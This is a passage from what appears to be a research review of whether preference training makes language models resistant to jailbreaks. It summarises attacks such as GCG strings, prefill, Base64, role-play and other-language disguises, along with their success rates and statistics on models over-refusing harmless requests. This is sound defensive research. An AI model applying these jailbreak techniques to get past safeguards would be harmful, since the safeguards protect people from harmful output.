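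Meta compared versions of the model trained with and without the hostile prompts during RLHF. The version trained with them got higher safety scores, with fewer answers near the bottom of the scale. In another test, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose, and the average helpfulness score hardly changed. Like Anthropic, Meta scored the answers with its own reward models.

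Human attackers gave Meta a more independent measure. They found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour against an early 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.45 after several rounds of attacks and retraining. Meta put data from each round into both SFT and preference training, so the drop shows that the whole process worked but not which stage was responsible. A small drawback was that the model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test, and a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

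### Attack strings against thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy's 2025 paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, expands their 2024 study of GCG, a gradient-based attack that adds a string of tokens to a request. They tested a claim from the original GCG paper that a string optimised on one model will usually work on others. Six of their 13 open models had preference training for safety: two sizes of Google's Gemma, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and two versions of Starling. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and OpenChat, did not.

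GCG optimised each 20-token string on 25 harmful requests at once. Searches could run for up to 24 hours and took about 1,730 steps on average, more than three times the 500 in the original GCG paper. Meade and colleagues made three strings for each model or group of models and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. They also labelled 256 answers themselves, and their agreement with Llama Guard was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance.

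Meade and colleagues first tested GCG strings optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, as in the original GCG paper. The mean increase in attack success was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and the newer Starling, and close to zero on the other three preference-trained models. Some of the strings worked on models without such training, including Koala and MPT-7B-Chat. The pattern was similar for BEAST, which builds a string token by token without gradients, and AutoDAN, which repeatedly changes readable jailbreak prompts. OpenChat was an exception. It resisted the GCG strings despite having no preference training for safety, so such training is evidently not the only reason a model can resist strings optimised on other models.

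A harder test is to optimise the string on the model under attack. On Llama 2 13B Chat, these strings raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three strings drew no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. Strings optimised on one size of Llama 2 Chat also failed on the other size.

Meade and colleagues then attacked models whose safety training was only SFT. Three of these started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B. One was trained on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples (Saferpaca), another on answers that a language model wrote by following a short list of guidelines (SelfAlign), and a third on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows the share of plain requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged across five sets of requests, and the rise in attack success after 100 steps of GCG on the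 model itself.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers to plain requests (%) | Rise after 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 0.0 | 0 |
| Starling 7B β | Preference training | 1.0 | 0 |
| Distilled from Llama 2 Chat | SFT | 0.2 | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca 7B | SFT | 2.1 | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign 7B | SFT | 4.8 | 40 or more |
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 12.0 | 40 or more |

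On plain requests, three of the four SFT models look nearly as safe as the preference-trained ones, and the distilled model does better than Starling. After 100 steps of GCG, a fifth of a normal search in the original GCG paper, every preference-trained model is safer than every SFT model.

The strings that jailbroke the SFT models also worked on new requests. Meade and colleagues tried them on 25 new requests from the same source and on four other sets, which covered subjects such as hate speech and tax fraud. In all four models whose results they describe in detail, the strings raised attack success more on the 25 new requests than on the 25 used for the search. The strings also worked on the other sets, though noticeably less well on requests from the HH dataset. An attacker who finds one good string for such a model can therefore append it to almost any request.

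### The model distilled from Llama 2 Chat

The comparison with the distilled model is the most informative. Meade and colleagues took users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and had Llama 2 7B Chat answer them. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on those answers to test whether a model that imitates Llama 2 Chat also inherits its resistance to attack strings.

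Unlike most of the models in the study, Llama 2 Chat and its copy differ little in pretraining, size or how readily they refuse. Both started from the same pretrained weights and trained with the same chat template and system prompt, and they refuse plain requests at almost the same rate. Yet GCG's success rate against the copy rose by at least 40 points in the same time that it made no progress against the original. This suggests that neither pretraining nor a strong habit of refusing is enough to explain Llama 2 Chat's resistance to GCG.

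Supporters of preference training would predict roughly this result, but the copy may have been weak because its training data contained few hostile prompts, rather than because it contained no rejected answers. Llama 2 Chat was trained on many hostile prompts written by people trying to break it. ShareGPT probably contains few of these, since most people who share a conversation with ChatGPT aren't attacking it. To test this explanation, someone could have Llama 2 Chat answer the prompts that Meta's annotators wrote, then fine-tune a second copy on those answers. If that copy resisted GCG, imitation would be enough without preference training.

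### Other explanations for the gap

The two groups of models had different system prompts. Llama 2 Chat and Starling had a long one telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Vicuna and Guanaco had a sentence about being helpful, detailed and polite. OpenChat also had the long prompt, which may be why it resisted the borrowed strings. But the system prompt can't fully explain the difference between the groups, because borrowed strings also failed on Gemma, which had no system prompt, and the three SFT models built on Llama 2 were quickly jailbroken even though they had been trained with the same long prompt as Llama 2 Chat.

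Red-teaming, in which people attack a model so that its developer can fix what they find, is harder to rule out as an explanation. More than 350 people attacked Llama 2 during development. Meade and colleagues note that several of their preference-trained models had extensive red-teaming, and they name data and scale as other factors that could matter. A developer that can afford RLHF can usually also afford to pay people to attack its models, so released models that have had one tend to have had the other.

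The study includes one pair of models that differ mainly in training method. Meade and colleagues took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained one copy with SFT and another with DPO, both on the HH dataset. The DPO copy was jailbroken as fast as the SFT copy, and attack success rose by a similar amount in both. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. This is plausible, since GCG also worked often on Llama 3.2 1B in the tests by Wang and colleagues, even though Meta uses DPO. It is also unclear how much a model can learn about refusal from the HH pairs, since most of them concern helpfulness. Still, the best-controlled comparison in the study shows no benefit from preference training, and the evidence for a benefit comes from comparisons with weaker controls.

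The attack may also have been too weak to test the models fully. GCG was the only attack that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on the preference-trained models, and many of its searches had not succeeded when the 24 hours ran out. A failed search doesn't prove that no working string exists, and they don't claim that it does. Results also varied a lot between searches, so an attacker who runs several and keeps the best string will do better than the average suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 31% success rate for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, far above the 4 points here, although the two set-ups probably differ in several ways. Later adaptive attacks have done much better than GCG on some of the same models.

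Meade and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that a day of searching already takes more computing power than an average attacker has. That is a fair argument if the worry is casual misuse. Their results are good evidence that GCG needs much more computing power to jailbreak Llama 2 Chat than to jailbreak a model with SFT alone, and that obstacle is useful even if a different method works. It is less useful for an open model, because one person with enough computing power can find a string that works and post it for everyone who has downloaded the same weights.

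### Training on a model's own unsafe answers

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tests each model before and after further preference training, which avoids the problem of comparing unlike models. The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. All were finished chat models that their developers had already trained with DPO.

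The Egida dataset contains 2,949 harmful requests from nine public sources, sorted by hand into 27 topics. Applying 20 styles of attack to each request gave 61,830 prompts, including the plain versions. The attacks are mostly templates. They wrap the request in a story, ask for the answer in Python or LaTeX, forbid the model to use certain words, or put the request into the past tense.

Next, they ran each model on the training part of Egida and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected half of a preference pair, and the chosen half was a safe answer from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small. Each of the four models had its own training set of between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. This setup is close to ideal for preference training, since every update lowers the probability of a harmful answer that the model gave under attack.

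The test used whole topics and styles of attack that were kept out of training. The models trained on topics such as violent crime, cybercrime and hate speech, and were tested on weapons, drugs, fraud and health. The test attacks were DAN (a well-known persona without rules), seven templates from the FuzzLLM tool, and one version of the ReNeLLM attack. The separation isn't perfect, because the training data included two other versions of ReNeLLM.

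After DPO on all the training pairs, the attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that the most successful of the held-out attack styles then worked about 5% of the time. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily as they added data. They estimate that the largest training runs in the main experiments cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at current prices for rented hardware.

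They also varied the number of topics and attack styles in the training data. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. This mildly supports the view, because if a model had only memorised the templates it trained on, a wider range of templates should have made a large difference on new ones.

Model family mattered more than size. Before the extra training, the larger model in each family was safer than the smaller one, but after training on 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the developers' technical reports, since both families had pretraining sets of similar size and had been through DPO. The most effective attacks also differed from model to model, even within a family. A developer can't assume that pairs which protect one model will protect another equally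 well.

### Over-refusal and the reliability of the judge

To check whether the models had become more likely to refuse everything, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests on the full version of OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 requests, and on its hard version. With up to about 6,500 training pairs, refusals stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, so a general increase in refusing can't easily explain the improvement in those three. The models might still have learned to refuse anything in a jailbreak template, which OR-Bench doesn't test.

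The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which was also the safest of the four. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose sharply after 2,000 pairs, to more than 20% on both versions at close to 4,000 pairs. Its written answers to general knowledge questions also matched the reference answers much less closely, though it could still pick the right option in multiple-choice tests.

The smaller Llama model also refused more harmless requests when trained on much more data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added prompts from other sources to make training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50,000, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the requests in the full version of OR-Bench and up to 70% in the hard version. Qwen 2.5 72B showed no such increase even at 100,000. The models that gained the most protection from DPO were therefore also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. It seems odd that Garcia-Gasulla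 and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data, because that is the obvious way to teach a model what it should still answer.

Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and five of the researchers checked its judgments on 1,000 requests answered by ten different models. Three of the five labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Excluding the uncertain labels, they agreed with Llama Guard 77.67% of the time and with each other 75.48% of the time. Agreement was high on weapons and cybercrime and lower on misinformation.

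The chosen answers came from other models and could have changed the style of the trained models' answers, so the judge may have made different mistakes before and after training. But many of the new answers are presumably refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. The fall in attack success is probably real, but its size is less certain than the figures suggest.

### What the before-and-after results leave open

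In the Egida experiments, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues controlled the starting model but tested only DPO, without an SFT comparison. They could have trained the models to imitate the same safe answers to the same prompts without showing them the unsafe ones. If that had lowered attack success just as much, the benefit would have come from training on jailbreak prompts, and the rejected answers would have added nothing. The same uncertainty affects the model distilled from Llama 2 Chat. Meade and colleagues did compare SFT with preference training, but mostly on different data.

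The Egida results count against the stronger claim that preference training in general is enough to prevent jailbreaks. Meta and Alibaba had already trained the models with DPO on very large sets of preference data, but jailbreak templates from 2023 and 2024 still often got harmful answers. Further training on a few thousand preference pairs with jailbreaks in the prompts removed much of the problem, cutting jailbreak success by up to 30 points, so training on attacks seems to have made the difference.

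*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with several steering methods, which change a model's internal activations while it runs, and gives every method the same training data. On three base models, DPO had the lowest attack success rate under both attacks tested: AIM, a persona template, and an instruction not to use the usual words of refusal. DPO also improved with more data, and steering generally did not match it. A steering method called Flow could compete with DPO when safety data were scarce but good.

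The paper also reports results after fine-tuning the models on harmless data, as people who download open models often do. DPO still had the lowest attack success rate, but its rate had risen more than any other method's, by an average of 27.1 percentage points across the two attacks. Its refusal rate on harmless requests also fell, from 27.7% to 17.5%. Both changes would make sense if DPO had partly taught the model a general tendency to refuse, which the fine-tuning then weakened.

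## The case that it teaches refusal of plain requests and little more

On this view, preference training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble those in its training data, but the model keeps everything it learned in pretraining and can still give harmful answers to other prompts. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that looks different or one that more strongly encourages the model to comply. People who hold this view can accept that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues cut jailbreak success by training on jailbreaks, but they would say that the training widened the range of prompts the model refuses and that prompts outside that range still work.

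### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails under attack. One is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. In their example, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign. But if the user also tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, willing sentence, refusing means disobeying an instruction that looks innocent. Once the model has written that sentence, a refusal is also an unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree to something and then refuse it in the next line.

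The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never seen refused. Wei and colleagues wrote the stop-sign question in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused the question in English but answered the Base64 version.

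They tried about 30 attacks, most of them built from these two ideas, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 32 requests came from the two companies' own safety testing. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when told to open with a sentence agreeing to help, and to 6% when told to open with only "Hello!". The content of the opening therefore seems to matter, though the difference is between seven requests and two. Base64 worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4, the more capable model, but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoding.

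Claude v1.3 refused every request inside a role-play prompt, although several of the same prompts worked against GPT-4 on at least half of the requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. The model also refused a harmless control request in those prompts, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the template. The training didn't protect it from other kinds of attack, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got a harmful answer.

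Wei and colleagues doubt that more data or larger models will solve competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. They trace competing objectives to the training objective, since RLHF also penalises departure from the reference model, and they expect mismatched generalisation to get worse as models learn to read more kinds of text. However, they had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

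### What researchers have repeated on later models

The success rates in *Jailbroken* are out of date because developers have long since replaced the closed models it tested. Its two explanations have held up better, though the later evidence is uneven.

Some open models from 2024 show mismatched generalisation across languages. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested released chat models on SORRY-Bench and its 20 fixed rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 3.4% of plain requests in English and an average of 21.4% in other languages. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 7.5% and 26.6%. Results varied widely between languages, so an attacker who picks the least protected language would do better than these averages. The older Llama 2 7B Chat had almost no gap, at 6.4% and 8.1%, so safety training doesn't always leave other languages unprotected.

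Encoded requests almost never worked in these tests, but that is weak evidence that safety training stops them. Even the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of them. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, it probably couldn't handle the encodings.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models and tested them on StrongREJECT requests in seven forms, partly modelled on those of Wei and colleagues. The forms include personas, simple ciphers and the request on its own. Competing objectives are harder to isolate here because the published success rates combine all seven forms. The models were also tested on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and on the harmless requests in XSTest.

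The SFT results closely fit this view. After SFT on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones, Llama 3.1 8B refused 59.6% of the harmless requests, up from 6.0%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell only from 55.5% to 47.8%. We would expect these results if the model had learned to react to alarming words and often missed harmful requests without them.

Preference training did better. Nguyen and colleagues trained another copy with ORPO, a method that imitates the chosen answer and lowers the odds of the rejected one. That copy had an ASR of 21.8% on WildJailbreak and refused 34.4% of the harmless requests. The preference data came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset that, judging by its origins, consists mostly of direct questions rather than jailbreaks. The training therefore seems to have carried over to disguised requests, which is evidence against the view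 that preference training teaches only refusal of plain ones. But the ORPO copy trained on 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails and the SFT copy on only 4,000, so the difference in data may explain part of the improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the direction in each model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from those it answers. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with written reasons. Preference training may therefore strengthen much the same kind of refusal that SFT produces.

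### The first few tokens of an answer

A different line of evidence concerns where in an answer the effects of safety training appear. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their released chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer y to each request x. At every position k, they gave both versions of the model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

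$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The chat model differed greatly from the pretrained model over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

Qi and colleagues found that the chat models' refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. They then had pretrained models continue from the opening words of a refusal. With no opening supplied, the pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate was 2.1%. A model without safety training can already complete a refusal, so training can achieve a low attack success rate on plain requests just by making those opening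 words likely.

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer only once in 1,000 attempts at a plain request, but finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts. It will look almost perfectly safe on that request, but an attacker who can get it to start will succeed nine times in ten. Qi and colleagues found something close to this. When they supplied the first five tokens of the harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from nearly zero to 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Anyone who runs an open model can supply the start of its answer. An attacker who can only write prompts has to make the model more likely to start a harmful answer itself, as GCG is designed to do.

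Further fine-tuning also acts mostly on these first tokens. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalized changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and penalized changes for later tokens much less, the same examples raised the ASR only to 4.6%. This may help explain why, in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened DPO's protection so much.

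The weakness also appears in models released after early 2024. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found it in large recent open models from several developers, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

### Why training might stop at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write SFT examples don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. RLHF scores the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

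Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause in how language models learn. After the first words of a refusal, the pretrained model can already predict the rest with some confidence, so the remaining tokens have little left to teach it. Their theorem assumes that beyond some position t_c, the pretrained model gives the next token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. When training starts, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions then satisfies

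$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for } t>t_c$$

where C is a limit on how sharply the model's raw outputs can change with its weights. When ε is small, later tokens contribute little to the update. Lyu and colleagues show that this applies to both SFT and DPO, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument that includes RLHF.

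The theorem describes an idealised case, and real models meet its assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C and guarantees no reduction.

### What happens when the training goes deeper

If the data are at fault, different data should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. In half of the training cases, they left out the harmful opening so that the refusal came first, as usual, and in the other half they kept between 1 and 100 tokens of it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples together with harmless requests, which they paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its behaviour on such requests.

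The retrained model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's well into a harmful answer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after retraining, in percent. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
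| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. GCG still worked on almost a fifth of the requests, so deeper training doesn't remove the problem. GCG's success rate before the retraining was also far above the near-zero increases that Meade and colleagues measured on the same model.

Qi and colleagues trained models to refuse after a harmful opening using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no rejected answers. Their result makes it hard to blame shallow refusal on preference training in particular, or to claim that only preference pairs can fix it. It also fits the theorem of Lyu and colleagues better than it might seem to, because a refusal after a harmful opening has low probability under the pretrained model, so the gradient there can be large.

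### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the most general argument for the view. They prove that, under certain conditions, a prompt exists that will bring out a behaviour however rare training has made it. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

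$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The theorem needs three premises:

- The weight α of the ill-behaved part is above zero. Training may make it tiny, but doesn't remove it.
- The ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give the next sentence is still more than β.

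It follows that for any small ε, some prompt pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The number of sentences this takes is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the model is writing. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β, so the small starting weight α soon stops mattering. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, five sentences are enough. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs seven. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also raises the bound, in proportion to the system prompt's length.

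To estimate these quantities, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show a bad version of a trait such as agreeableness. They used that copy in place of P₋ and fed its sentences to the original model, which took on the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences. They also estimated β to be five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained one. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with each sentence of the prompt, though they leave this as an open conjecture.

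The theorem may be limited evidence about realistic jailbreaks. It shows that a prompt exists, but its recipe for constructing one requires samples from P₋, which nobody can separate from a real model. The fine-tuned copy is a stand-in for P₋, and someone who already has a copy that behaves badly has little need to jailbreak the original. The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence, so a rude or hostile sentence would count, whereas a useful answer to a harmful request has to stay on topic and be correct for several paragraphs.

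The theorem depends mostly on its second and third premises. Any language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but that doesn't mean it contains a part that stays bad after every possible prompt and always stays easy to tell from the rest. If training taught a model to recover from a bad start, as Qi and colleagues tried to do, the premises might no longer describe it well. The theorem also applies to SFT, DPO and RLHF alike as long as the premises hold, so it can't be used to compare them.

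### Refusing without reasoning

Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request has inferred why it is harmful. They first trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the classifiers told harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly 100% accuracy, even in the earliest layers. Accuracy at telling right from wrong answers to common-sense questions was much lower, near chance in the first 11 layers and a little over 60% later.

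They then switched off the 10% of attention heads in those 11 layers that had been most informative about the common-sense questions. Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on the questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%. If refusals depended on reasoning, they should have become less frequent too, but the model's share of safe answers to harmful requests only fell from 100% to 99.6%. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern.

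Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful. The models may still recognise harm. The classifiers suggest that plain harmful requests are very easy to recognise, and a model hardly needs to reason about them. A more informative test would use disguised requests whose harm only reasoning can reveal, and compare how often the model refuses them with and without the heads. The harmless requests were also ordinary factual questions, so the classifiers may have picked up differences in subject or style.

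In the second half of the study, models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. They trained on explanations that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote for 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones. Even then, about 15% of the remaining failures had either sound reasoning followed by a harmful answer or faulty reasoning followed by a safe one.

Alignment-weighted DPO is meant to correct this. A judge separately scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the final answer in both the chosen and the rejected response. The method computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and another for the answer, and weights each by its share of the difference in harmfulness between the two responses. If the responses differ by one point in their reasoning and three in their answers, the answer loss gets 75% of the weight.

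The table shows the ASR of Llama 2 7B, in percent, after each kind of training. The last column is the average over the plain requests and all 20 rewrites, some of which the table does not show.

| Training | Plain | Changed writing style | Other languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 78.2 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 41.3 |
| SFT with refusals | 43.9 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 26.0 |
| SFT with refusals and reasons | 14.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
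| SFT with refusals, then ordinary DPO | 6.6 | 5.8 | 26.4 | 9.1 |
| SFT with reasons, then alignment-weighted DPO | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for both plain requests and changes of style, but left it at 26.4% for requests in other languages, which is another case of mismatched generalisation. This doesn't happen in every model, as ordinary DPO lowered the ASR in other languages to 1.8% on Llama 3.1 8B.

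The last two rows differ in more than the weighting. The alignment-weighted model had learned to give reasons, and its preference data came from WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, while the ordinary DPO model had neither advantage. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data with Llama 3.1 8B, and the weighted version was safer and scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

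Nguyen and colleagues tested adding reasons to SFT with a similar mix of data and got a less encouraging result. The reasons cut Llama 3.1 8B's ASR from 34.3% to 6.7% on the StrongREJECT requests, but only from 47.8% to 45.3% on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are more varied. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 59.6% to 42.8%. Reasons seem to help a model see that an alarming word can be innocent, and they help against simple disguises. Hu and colleagues found that their own models did much better on safety than two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 built for reasoning, so general skill at reasoning isn't enough either.

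### Replies to this view

One reply is that a barrier can be useful even if attackers can get past it, as with the computing power that GCG needs against Llama 2 Chat. Wolf and colleagues accept a version of this point. In their bound, an attacker needs a longer prompt when α is smaller, so a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. But the required length grows slowly as α shrinks, and the user of an open model sets the limit.

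A more damaging reply is that refusal is shallow because of how developers have trained their models so far, and that preference training can also change later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, log-probability fell by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. If these are natural logarithms, even standard DPO made a typical token there about 27 times less likely. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference training changes only the opening words, though Qi and colleagues measured different models, so the results may not be comparable.

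Two other defences train the model to assess a request before answering it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that the trained model differs greatly from the original throughout its reasoning and answer on harmful requests, but only slightly on ordinary ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the differences are concentrated around the point where the model decides whether to comply. These measurements show where the training took effect, but not whether it will stop an attack.

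Models do seem to have the information they would need for deeper refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) stopped models partway through their answers, inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that marker. Across several model families, the classifier detected harmful answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. The same test worked much less well on the last token the model had written. So a model's activations, read at the right place, can clearly indicate harm even while the model is writing a harmful answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against overgeneralizing from such findings: some refusals may depend on a few identifiable components in particular models, but that doesn't make all safety training a filter added at the end.

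## The case that preference training for helpfulness makes jailbreaks easier

Most public preference data reward the more useful of two answers, and a refusal is rarely useful to the person who asked. On this view, training on such data weakens the tendency to refuse that a model learned in SFT. The formulas behind RLHF and DPO allow this. In the bank robbery example, if the reward model scored the plan one point above the refusal instead of one point below, the refusal rate would fall from 60% to 17%.

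The preference data don't have to contain harmful requests for this to happen. If nearly all the chosen answers go straight to the task, a model may learn to do that with every request. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that a few harmless preference pairs favouring answers over refusals were enough to weaken refusal of harmful requests. Consistent with this, crowdworkers could easily push the Anthropic models trained only on the helpful part of the HH dataset into harmful behaviour.

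Helpfulness training could also help an attacker without weakening refusals. Many jailbreaks hide the request in long or complicated instructions, and a model that follows instructions better is more likely to do what the attacker wants.

### Three models before and after DPO

The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who tested 59 small open chat models. Their paper is due to appear at the security conference CCS in November 2026. They used 70 requests, five in each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and health advice. Five of the eleven attacks use gradients, including GCG. The others are fixed templates, PAIR, PAP, Crescendo, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, which places the request in an elaborate template and then adjusts a string at the end by random search. On average across these attacks and the plain requests, 61% of the models gave harmful answers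 more than 40% of the time.

For three of the models, the developers released both the SFT version and the version then trained with DPO. Each pair shares the same pretraining and SFT, which removes most of the differences that make released models hard to compare. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. The gradient column is the mean of the five gradient attacks, and the last column is the mean of all twelve tests, including the plain requests.

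| Model | Plain request | Fixed templates | PAIR | SimpleAdaptive | Gradient attacks | Crescendo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B, SFT | 18.6 | 36.0 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 27.3 | 47.1 | 41.7 |
| MiniCPM-2B, SFT and DPO | 45.7 | 54.3 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 60.5 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B, SFT | 61.4 | 39.1 | 77.1 | 38.6 | 57.5 | 37.1 | 53.3 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B, SFT and DPO | 60.0 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 48.6 | 62.7 |
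| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, SFT | 41.4 | 38.9 | 80.0 | 35.7 | 63.0 | 44.3 | 55.7 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, SFT and DPO | 51.4 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 32.9 | 62.7 |

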